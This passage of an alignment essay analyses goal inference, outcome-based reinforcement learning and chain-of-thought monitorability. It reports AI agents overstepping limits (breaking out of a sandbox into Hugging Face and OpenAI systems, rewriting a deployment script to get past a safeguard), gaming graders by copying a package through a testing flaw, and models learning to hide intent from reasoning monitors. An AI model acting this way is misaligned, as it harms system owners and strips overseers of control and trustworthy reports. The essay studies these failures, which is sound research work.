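| Reversed saver | Spend as much as possible | Turns its goal into the opposite, then plans like the mistaken saver |

The mistaken saver expects a lower price at X both times, so it goes there both times. The loyal customer scores buying from X at 1 and buying from Y at 0, so it buys from X. The self-defeating avoider scores X at −1 and Y at 0, but it chooses the option with the lower score, so it also buys from X. The creature of habit scores every option at 0, so the scores don't affect its choice. The reversed saver has the opposite goal and a planner that reverses goals, so the reversals cancel out. In symbols, (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

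Watching more purchases would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy, as the creature of habit does.

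Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reveal whether the assistant is trying to save money or waste it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Anyone who has both can work out the policy in one short step, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions can construct the loyal customer, the creature of habit or the self-defeating avoider from the policy, so all three are close to the minimum. The reversed saver is about as simple as the mistaken saver, since it differs only by two minus signs. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though what counts as reasonable is an open problem.

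Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is probably more complex than the strange alternatives, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is a conjecture about humans, but the theorem applies to the policy of any agent, including an AI system.

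The theorem gives the "wrong goal" objection only limited support, because anyone can redescribe a mistaken saver as a loyal customer, or a loyal customer as a mistaken saver. A redescription that fits any behaviour is not evidence for either side. Großmann similarly argues that unless somebody specifies the intention in advance, almost any harmful consequence can be called unintended afterwards. The objection therefore doesn't refute premise 2, but behaviour alone can't show that a particular system has the right goal and reasons badly.

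### Evidence that could separate them

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Anyone who investigates an AI system will need some too, but can choose modest ones and design experiments around them.

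One option is to change the system's beliefs. If the principal shows the assistant an accurate price list, the mistaken saver should start buying ink at Y, while the loyal customer should stay with X. The theorem still applies, because having just read a price list is one more situation, and the assistant's goal could be to buy from X except after reading price lists. Ruling this out requires assuming that the list changes what the assistant believes and not what it wants. That is usually reasonable, but the assistant might distrust the list or take it as a hint to buy from Y.

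A false belief should also affect tasks where it doesn't serve the suspected goal. Suppose the assistant has to sell some spare paper, and each shop buys paper at its own listed price. The mistaken saver thinks X has low prices, so it should sell to Y, while the loyal customer should still sell to X. This test assumes that the assistant uses the same beliefs when it buys and when it sells.

The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shows why such tests would be useful. Großmann quotes a message from one of the agents, reported by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Its goal may have been to stay within scope, but it gave far too much weight to what the other agents were doing. Or its goal may have been to finish the task by any means, and it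 mentioned its peers only as an excuse. An investigator could rerun the situation and tell the agent that its peers had stopped. If it stopped too, their behaviour was probably one of its decision criteria. If it found a new reason to continue, a wrong goal would become more likely.

Investigators can also look inside the system, because the theorem covers only behaviour and the five assistants make the same purchases through different computations. A researcher might find an internal estimate of X's prices, alter it, and see whether the purchases change. But it is hard to decide which computation counts as the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and internal methods of detecting goals, and finds that one behavioural measure gives unintuitive results in extreme cases.

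Investigators also cannot assume that a system's goal is the same as its training objective. LaCroix comes close to assuming this by equating an AI system's values with its programmed objective function. Christiano considers the assumption a mistake, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people are not motivated to maximise it.

### When the label matters

How a failure is classified matters when it changes the remedy. A price list would correct the mistaken saver, but it might only help the loyal customer justify its choice, which is why the loyal customer needs training that changes its goal. More accurate beliefs can even do harm, as with the warehouse assistant that had the wrong goal and reported the hazard only because of a false belief. A calculator or a stronger model will solve the problem for an assistant that can't compare prices in different currencies.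 But if the assistant can compare them and doesn't because it is used to buying from X, a stronger model may have the same habit.

How the fault is classified also affects how far the principal should trust the system on other tasks. A false belief about X's prices spoils only decisions that depend on those prices, but a desire to benefit X could influence anything the assistant does that affects the shop, including what it tells its principal about the alternatives.

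For some purposes, though, the cause doesn't matter. If the principal sets a spending limit of 25 on ink, the limit blocks the purchase from X whichever of the five assistants attempts it. Training that scores only the amount spent likewise penalises all five for paying 30, and it rewards a switch to Y whether the assistant has learned to compare prices or only to buy ink at Y.

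## What rewarding results does and does not constrain

Training that scores only the amount spent is an example of outcome supervision, which scores only the final answer or result. Premise 3 is that such training constrains reasoning only as far as the reasoning affects the results. This follows almost directly from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. How much it matters is harder to settle, because that depends on how often bad reasoning leads to good results.

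### The objective and its optimum

Call the task *x*, the model's reasoning *z* and its final answer *y*. A path is one combination of *z* and *y*. Let *π*₀ be the probability that the starting model gives to a path, and *π* the probability that the trained model gives to it. With the drift penalty described earlier, training aims to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × *D*(*π*, *π*₀)

The reward *r* depends only on the task and the answer, not on the reasoning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* measures how far the trained model has moved, and is the average of ln(*π*/*π*₀) over the paths the trained model writes. The number *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

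For a single task, the best possible *π* has an exact formula. Define a new set of probabilities, *q*:

*q* = *π*₀ × exp(*r*/*β*) / *C*

Here *C* is the sum of *π*₀ × exp(*r*/*β*) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r* = *β* ln(*q*/*π*₀) + *β* ln *C*. Putting this into the objective cancels *π*₀ and leaves

*β* ln *C* − *β* × *D*(*π*, *q*)

The first term is the same whatever the trained model does. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *π* equals *q*, so *q* is the optimum. For any two paths *a* and *b*, *C* cancels as well:

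*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*) = *π*₀(*a*) / *π*₀(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / *β*)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the paths keep their starting ratio. Training can make both more common and lower-scoring paths less common, but it doesn't favor the better-reasoned of the two.

Suppose Y sells ink for less than X, and the assistant's reward is 1 for buying at Y and 0 for buying at X. At the start, it compares the prices and picks Y on 50% of attempts. On 30%, it takes a shortcut and picks Y because the last order went there. On the other 20%, it picks X.

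| Path | Start | Optimum, *β* = 1 | Optimum, *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.1, bonus for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices, buys at Y | 50% | 57.2% | 62.5% | 38% |
| Repeats the last order, buys at Y | 30% | 34.3% | 37.5% | 62% |
| Buys at X | 20% | 8.4% | about 0.001% | less than 0.001% |

With the weaker penalty, *β* = 0.1, the failing path nearly disappears, and the other two stay in a ratio of 5 to 3. The assistant now almost always makes the right purchase, but more than a third of its purchases still come from a habit.

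In the last column, the developer wants cheaper responses and adds 0.1 to the reward for a short chain of thought, which only the shortcut earns. The bonus is a tenth of the reward for a correct purchase, but it multiplies the shortcut's side of the ratio by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so 5:3 becomes roughly 5:8. Once both paths succeed, small reward differences unrelated to correctness can decide which kind of reasoning prevails.

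Real penalties can be much weaker than this. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model with a *β* of 0.001, at which a bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect if training reached the optimum. Training usually stops well short of the optimum. The effect of a bonus would also build up if the frozen copy were replaced during training, as DeepSeek does. If each stretch of training reached its own optimum, the ratio would be about 5 to 8 after the first stretch and 5 to 22 after the second, while paths with equal rewards would stay at 5 to 3.

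The formula simplifies real training. A network doesn't store a separate probability for each path, so a change in how it handles one task affects others. The more common path can also increase its lead for a while, because the model samples it more often and training therefore strengthens it more often. If fine-tuning on good examples has raised the sound path's probability to 90% before reinforcement learning begins, rewarding results will preserve that advantage, so the formula doesn't imply that the reasoning will be bad.

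### When shortcuts fail

Prices change, though, and an assistant that repeats its last order will sometimes overpay. The formula above treats each task separately, but if the assistant can't tell in advance which orders will go wrong, what counts is the average reward of each habit over all of them. Suppose that comparing prices always works. With *β* = 0.1, the ratio at the optimum then depends on how often the shortcut works:

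| Shortcut succeeds on | Comparing prices : repeating the last order |
|---|---|
| 100% of orders | 5 : 3 |
| 99% | 5 : 2.7 |
| 90% | 5 : 1.1 |
| 60% | 5 : 0.05 |

Rewarding results therefore does constrain reasoning when bad reasoning produces wrong results. Training nearly eliminates a shortcut that fails on four orders in ten. R1-Zero learned to recheck its steps from rewards for format and correct answers alone. A natural explanation is that rechecking catches mistakes that would have lost it the reward.

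Training barely penalizes a shortcut that fails once in a hundred orders. A smaller *β* would penalize it more, but would also magnify any accidental bonus. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe the same problem in self-driving cars that learn to imitate human drivers. One model may predict ordinary driving on a wide road slightly better than another but respond much worse to a rare hazard. Because wide roads are common, the more dangerous model can score higher.

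Luck also makes rewards less reliable. In the warehouse, staying silent about a loose rack leads to an average loss of 15 units, while reporting it leads to a loss of 10, so a reward based on actual losses favours reporting in the long run. But over five such cases, there is a 44% chance that no accident happens, and then an assistant that stayed silent earns more reward than one that reported.

Mathematical proof is the exception. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides the reward, the reward measures what is wanted, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out. The checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. In most tasks, the system gives an answer or takes an action, and a grader can accept either without accepting the argument for it.

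### What an accurate verdict requires

A less extreme case is a model that judges solutions. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a mathematics problem and a proposed solution split into steps. The model wrote a chain of thought, labelled each step valid or invalid, and then gave a verdict on the final answer. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of whether the step labels were accurate.

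In one example, the problem asks for 0 raised to an enormous power. The proposed solution answers 1, reasoning that any positive integer to the power of 0 is 1. A judge that notices the solution applies this rule backwards has good reason to reject the answer. Checking steps helps a judge reach verdicts, so rewarding verdicts might teach a model to check steps.

Fan and colleagues prove a version of this using information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Let *D* be whether the solution is really correct, *S* the true labels of its steps, *T* the judge's written reasoning, and *M* what the network has computed from the solution before it writes anything. *H* stands for uncertainty and *I* for information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the judge's verdicts are wrong with probability *e*, then

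*I*(*T*; *D* | *M*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *M*) − *H*(*e*)

where *H*(*e*) is the uncertainty of an event with probability *e*. The verdict depends only on *M* and *T*. If it is nearly always right, the two together must leave little doubt about *D*, and the written reasoning must have supplied whatever *M* lacked.

A second theorem moves from the verdict to the steps:

*I*(*T*; *S* | *M*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *D* | *M*) − *H*(*D* | *S*, *M*)

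The last term is the doubt that would remain about the final answer even if the judge knew which steps were valid. In mathematics it is usually small. Combining the theorems gives a minimum amount of information about the steps that the written reasoning must contain:

*I*(*T*; *S* | *M*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *M*) − *H*(*e*) − *H*(*D* | *S*, *M*)

The following figures are made up, but they show how quickly this guarantee can disappear.

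| Situation | Doubt before writing | Subtract for errors | Subtract for doubt the steps leave | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, 5% of verdicts wrong | 1 bit | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.61 bits |
| Judge can almost guess the verdict at a glance | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.1 | none |
| 30% of verdicts wrong | 1 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.02 bits |
| Valid steps often don't lead to success | 1 | 0.29 | 0.8 | none |

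Fan and colleagues identify these three ways the effect can weaken and add a fourth, in which the model is too weak to express the useful information as step-by-step reasoning.

Their experiments fit this account fairly well. They trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. Its score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first faulty step in a solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A sister model that was not initially a reasoning model improved by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts before giving the labels, but by only 0.7 when it had to give them immediately.

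The gains were smaller when the judge assessed the work of agents. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, and one model got worse on one of the four benchmarks. Agents can fail by gathering too little evidence or by leaving something out, as the warehouse assistant does when it never sends a report. In such cases there may be no obviously invalid step to find.

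Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rapidly became better at judging whether a solution was wrong, but its ability to find the faulty steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut for the first task. A version of the same model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks. Both models received the same kind of reward, so the difference came from their starting points, much as one would expect from the formula for the optimum.

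Under the theorems, a judge can be informative about a solution's steps without being sound. A judge that mislabeled every step would still provide complete information about which steps are valid, since a reader could swap the labels. The theorems also concern only a model that assesses finished solutions. A model that solves problems or makes decisions itself may have other ways to succeed.

### Right answers from flawed steps

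In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers.

One of their examples is a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit and has the wrong weight, and the task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The model weighs the two lightest coins against the two heaviest and draws conclusions from which side goes down. But the sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so the balance would tip even if every coin were genuine. The model's final answer, two weighings, is correct, and it gets the full reward.

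Ye and colleagues also describe what such cases do to training. Let *α* be the probability that the model reasons validly, and *ε* the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the average reward is

*α* + *ε*(1 − *α*)

Suppose a model reasons validly half the time and reaches the correct answer anyway on 35% of the rest. Its average reward is 0.675, and about 26% of its correct answers come from flawed reasoning, close to the measured share. The developer would see the same rise in reward to 0.74 whether training made valid reasoning more common (*α* rising from 0.5 to 0.6) or left *α* unchanged and made flawed reasoning reach correct answers more often (*ε* rising from 0.35 to 0.48).

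As long as *ε* is below 1, though, more valid reasoning always earns more reward, so outcome supervision does push training toward valid reasoning. A figure from one model at one time can't show which of the two routes training takes. Claude may also have misjudged some of the responses.

Wen and colleagues (2025) assessed reasoning as well as answers using CoT-Pass@K, a measure in which a model makes *K* attempts at a problem and succeeds only if at least one has both a correct answer and valid reasoning. According to Palandye and colleagues, Wen's team found that rewards for final answers alone can still influence the reasoning, and their study is one of several recent ones that report improvements in both answers and reasoning. This is consistent with the 26%, because valid reasoning can become more common during training while many correct answers still come from bad steps.

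Not all the evidence favours this view. Palandye and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, who found that training on outcomes alone often gave "flaky" reasoning. In their own experiment, Palandye and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on school arithmetic problems. Outcome supervision raised its accuracy from 33% to 54%, but on 45 problems examined closely, the share with logically well-formed reasoning fell from 0.56 to 0.40. I would not put much weight on that drop, because it amounts to about seven problems, in a model far smaller than any that people rely on for decisions. Rewarding only the reasoning steps gave an even lower share of well-formed reasoning, 0.22.

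### Rewards for good conduct

Pachocki thinks that grading a model's actions against a specification or constitution is very effective in the average case but brittle, because it relies heavily on which situations the graders cover in training and on how well the model generalises from them. Penalising an action makes the paths that lead to it less likely, but in situations that no grader covers, the only training signal is the reward for the task.

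Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose an agent can't complete a task by permitted means, so an honest attempt scores 0. Cheating scores 1 if undetected and 0 if caught. Even if the grader catches four cheats out of five, cheating averages 0.2. With *β* = 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds of cheating over honest failure by about 7. A penalty of more than 0.25 for each detected cheat would remove the advantage, but if the grader caught only one in five, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Another option is to reward the agent for admitting that it is stuck.

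Something similar seems to have contributed to the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access found ways around both restrictions. They left one another messages in a shared software service and later broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's research infrastructure, partly to look for solutions.

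Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they worked longer.

OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the agent questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on with "We just need solve. Fine." The grader checked the product, so the copied package scored well, just as a habitual purchase at Y does.

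OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July, and the claim rests on the company's own analysis. METR (2026) sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate independently, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

The agents did follow the rule against manipulating people. In terms of the objective, that rule made one group of harmful paths unattractive but had little effect on similar ones. An agent that had learned *why* it shouldn't manipulate people, for instance because it has no right to other people's systems or trust without their consent, would also have had a reason to stay out of Hugging Face. An agent that had learned only to avoid certain kinds of message would have had no such reason, yet training on those messages could have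 rewarded both agents equally.

### A test of staying in scope

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its models had learned something more general. It planted a second flag in the infrastructure surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, outside the authorised target but easier to reach. A well-aligned agent should leave this decoy alone however often its legitimate attempts fail. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

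OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large difference between the models. Sol's rate was 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort and 59.6% in a later version of the test, while Astra's was zero both times. Astra also solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI says it did not build training environments with decoys for this test. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is evidence that what it learned there carried over to a new setting, which counts against a pessimistic reading of premise 3.

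The cause of the improvement is less clear, because OpenAI changed its alignment work at every stage, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also taught Astra to think through examples of its principles in practice. Rewards for conduct may explain only part of the improvement.

According to the system card, the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard security challenges, run without the safeguards that protect the public product. OpenAI says a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Astra also reasoned about how the test might work, mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose. A model would score perfectly whether it left the decoy alone because the system belongs to someone else or because it suspected a trap.

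Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give some idea of how much testing a general conclusion would take. They treat what people want from a system as a large population of separate requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark, and ask how much worse the system does on the whole population than on the requirements used in training. To estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a scale where violations run from 0 to 1, their simpler method uses 3,506 newly drawn requirements with ten test cases each, plus the same number of cases from the training requirements. That many is sufficient, though fewer may be enough. But the new requirements must be a random sample of everything people want from the system, and nobody has a complete list to sample from. The decoy test covers something closer to a single requirement than to such a sample.

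Other tests in the system card gave less perfect results. When an error message or a content policy blocked a simulated office task, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Serious flags for misaligned behaviour fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra, though Astra searched for login credentials more often. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception.

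The UK's AI Security Institute set Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope in its chain of thought every time but still often went ahead. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its choices.

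## Does the written reasoning show what decides?

The doubt about whether Astra's written suspicions affected its choices applies to any chain of thought, but many researchers ignore it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looks at 1,000 papers from a single year that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, and estimates that 244 of them also treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

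### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness uses multiple-choice questions. An experimenter asks a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model answers C the first time and A the second, the hint probably caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether the second chain of thought mentions the hint.

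Some answers would change even without the hint, because the software picks tokens partly by chance. Suppose a model first gives an answer other than A to 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, 30 answers move to A, and 4 move to each of the two remaining options. Chance probably accounts for about 4 of the 30, so the hint explains about 26.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 difficult reasoning tasks and asked them to think step by step. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every solved example was A. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet only one of 426 explanations for the biased answers mentioned the cue.

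Neither model had been through the training that produces today's reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

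Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where following a planted hint earned the reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Outcome supervision doesn't reward a model for mentioning a hint. In their other training runs, outcome supervision made chains of thought more faithful at first, but Šekrst (2026) notes in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that the improvement soon levelled off.

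If a model rarely mentions the hints that decide its answers, a missing mention is only weak evidence that a hint didn't matter. Suppose a hint decides 40 answers out of 100, and the model never mentions a hint it didn't use. If it mentions the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint decides the answer, 10 chains of thought mention it and 90 don't. The hint decided 30 of those 90 answers, so finding no mention lowers the probability that the hint decided the answer only from 40% to 33%. If the model mentioned the hint in 98% of the cases where it decided the answer, finding no mention would lower that probability to about 1%.

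*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that part of this apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. A chain of thought has to leave things out because it compresses a large computation into a few sentences, but what remains can still be true. The warehouse assistant might write that 0.15 times 100 is more than 10 without saying which records the 0.15 came from. By this argument, fewer chains of thought count as misleading, but that doesn't help a principal much if the omitted detail determined the decision.

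The test also yields fewer usable cases when a model ignores hints. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all.

### Altering the text

Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) had a model write its reasoning, then cut it short, inserted a mistake or reworded it, and had the model answer from the altered version. If the model still answered "coffee beans" after someone deleted all but the first line of its reasoning about the coffee bean riddle, it evidently didn't need the deleted lines.

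Models varied widely in how much they relied on their written reasoning, and larger, more capable ones seemed to rely on it less. But size may not be the cause. Šekrst cites later work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, who found that the text's influence depends on how much computation a problem takes and whether the model was trained to reason, and that this influence is concentrated in short stretches of the text. Tutek and colleagues removed the information in a single reasoning step from the model's weights, and also found that only some steps mattered to the answer.

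If altering a line of the written reasoning changes the answer, the model was using what it had written. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the line, but it may also have noticed the planted mistake and corrected it, or reached the same result another way.

### Tracing the computation

Both kinds of test examine only the network's inputs and outputs. An attribution graph maps the internal computation that leads to one particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that was not trained as a reasoning model.

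They first trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computation using features, which are units that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or the last digit of a number. Only a few features are active at a time. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then dropped the weak links and grouped similar features to produce a simpler graph. To check the graph, they suppressed or strengthened features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions.

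The graph for 36 + 59 showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method children learn at school. *Unreliable narrators*, an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares reasoning traces to something a tutor might say to a student, and the comparison fits this case well.

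Haiku gave that explanation after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought. In another example, the misleading reasoning came before the answer. The prompt asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 was 4, so the answer was 4. The cosine is really about 0.755, which gives 3. According to the graph, Haiku got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, then presented the steps in the usual order.

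These examples show that a plausible calculation can be unfaithful even when nobody has trained the model to deceive, but they don't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the imitation network misses part of the original computation.

### When a model has to write

A professor's opinion takes almost no work to use, so it can affect an answer without leaving any trace in the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) argues that such cases give too bleak a picture, because a chain of thought doesn't have to report every mental step to be useful for safety. It recommends thinking of the text as a scratchpad, a tool for tasks that involve planning or remembering earlier steps.

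METR gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and studied whether an automated monitor could detect when they used the clue. METR found that if a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect that use. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. According to METR's summary, they found that the chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

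The explanation lies in how a transformer is built. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, argues that its architecture forces it to write out its reasoning on difficult tasks. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move from earlier tokens to later ones, but within the network it only ever moves up the stack. With *L* layers, the network can therefore carry out at most *L* operations in which each depends on the one before. Once it writes a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack and the result can go through all the layers again. After *T* tokens, the longest possible sequence is roughly

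*L* × *T*

A network with 60 layers can do 60 successive operations before it writes a token, and up to about 60,000 over 1,000 tokens. A calculation that needs more than 60 must therefore pass intermediate results through the text, though not necessarily in a form a person can read. R1-Zero's switching between English and Chinese was a mild example of this problem, and Korbak lists drift away from legible English among the threats to monitoring.

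A model can easily make most single judgments within its stack of layers, before it writes a word. For example, it can multiply 0.15 by 100, favour a familiar shop, recognise a harmful request or give a consideration half its proper weight. But to recreate a software package or prove a long theorem, it has to keep track of what it has already done.

Long tasks also contain many short judgments. An assistant that plans inspections for 200 racks would have to write out much of its plan, and a manager could follow how it built the schedule. But if the assistant gave too little weight to accidents each time it compared two racks, the text might never show that error. This seriously limits the necessity argument when it is applied to reasoning alignment, because many faults in beliefs and decision criteria are small enough to go unwritten.

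### Why OpenAI leaves the chain of thought alone

A model that has to write something down might still learn to disguise it. OpenAI tries to avoid this by scoring the results of the reasoning and leaving the chain of thought unsupervised. According to Pachocki, training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas in its chain of thought. This follows from the formula for outcome supervision, which gives the same score to two chains of thought that lead to the same answer, even if one openly describes a bad plan and the other conceals it.

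Supervising the reasoning directly could remove this protection. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study by OpenAI, found that agents trained too hard against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

The policy also shaped OpenAI's products. Pachocki says the company hid the chain of thought in o1-preview, its early reasoning model, mainly to protect the chain of thought from supervision pressure in the long term, and secondarily to stop others from training models on it. If users could read and rate the raw text, OpenAI would have a reason to make it more presentable. But because the text is hidden, the principal often can't inspect it and has to rely on the developer to do so.

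Pachocki acknowledges that leaving the written reasoning alone does not make a model write down tendencies that don't depend on that reasoning. An assistant that values every accident at half its true cost has no incentive to hide this, but also no need to write it down.

### A shrinking window

In July 2025, Pachocki and other researchers from several organisations described monitoring as useful but imperfect, and possibly fragile, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025). The paper also asked developers to evaluate and report how well people could monitor their models, as Constantin recounts in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

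Monitorability is a more practical measure than faithfulness because it covers only whether a reader can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues measured it in *Monitoring Monitorability* with three types of test. An intervention test changes something about the task and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model. A process test concerns how the model reached its answer, and an outcome-property test concerns some feature of the result. Most models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI's account of this work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), says that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

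Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is progressively diminishing, and gives three causes:

- **Reasoning blends with communication.** Agents exchange messages with people, tools and other AI systems as they reason. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the unsupervised text, a boundary they can also cross by accident.
- **Models are better at managing their own reasoning.** They have become more able to think about the process and manipulate it.
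- **Models need the text less.** Better pretraining has improved what they can do without it.

The evidence for the second cause is recent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

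AISI also measured how much models can do without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model AISI had tested could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. The times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and competition mathematics isn't typical of the decisions an assistant makes at work. Even so, the warehouse calculation is trivial by comparison, and current models may no longer need to write out their reasoning for many tasks that required it in 2025.

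*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the change to pretraining. It uses perplexity, a standard measure of how well a base model predicts text:

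perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written text. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's ability to control what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

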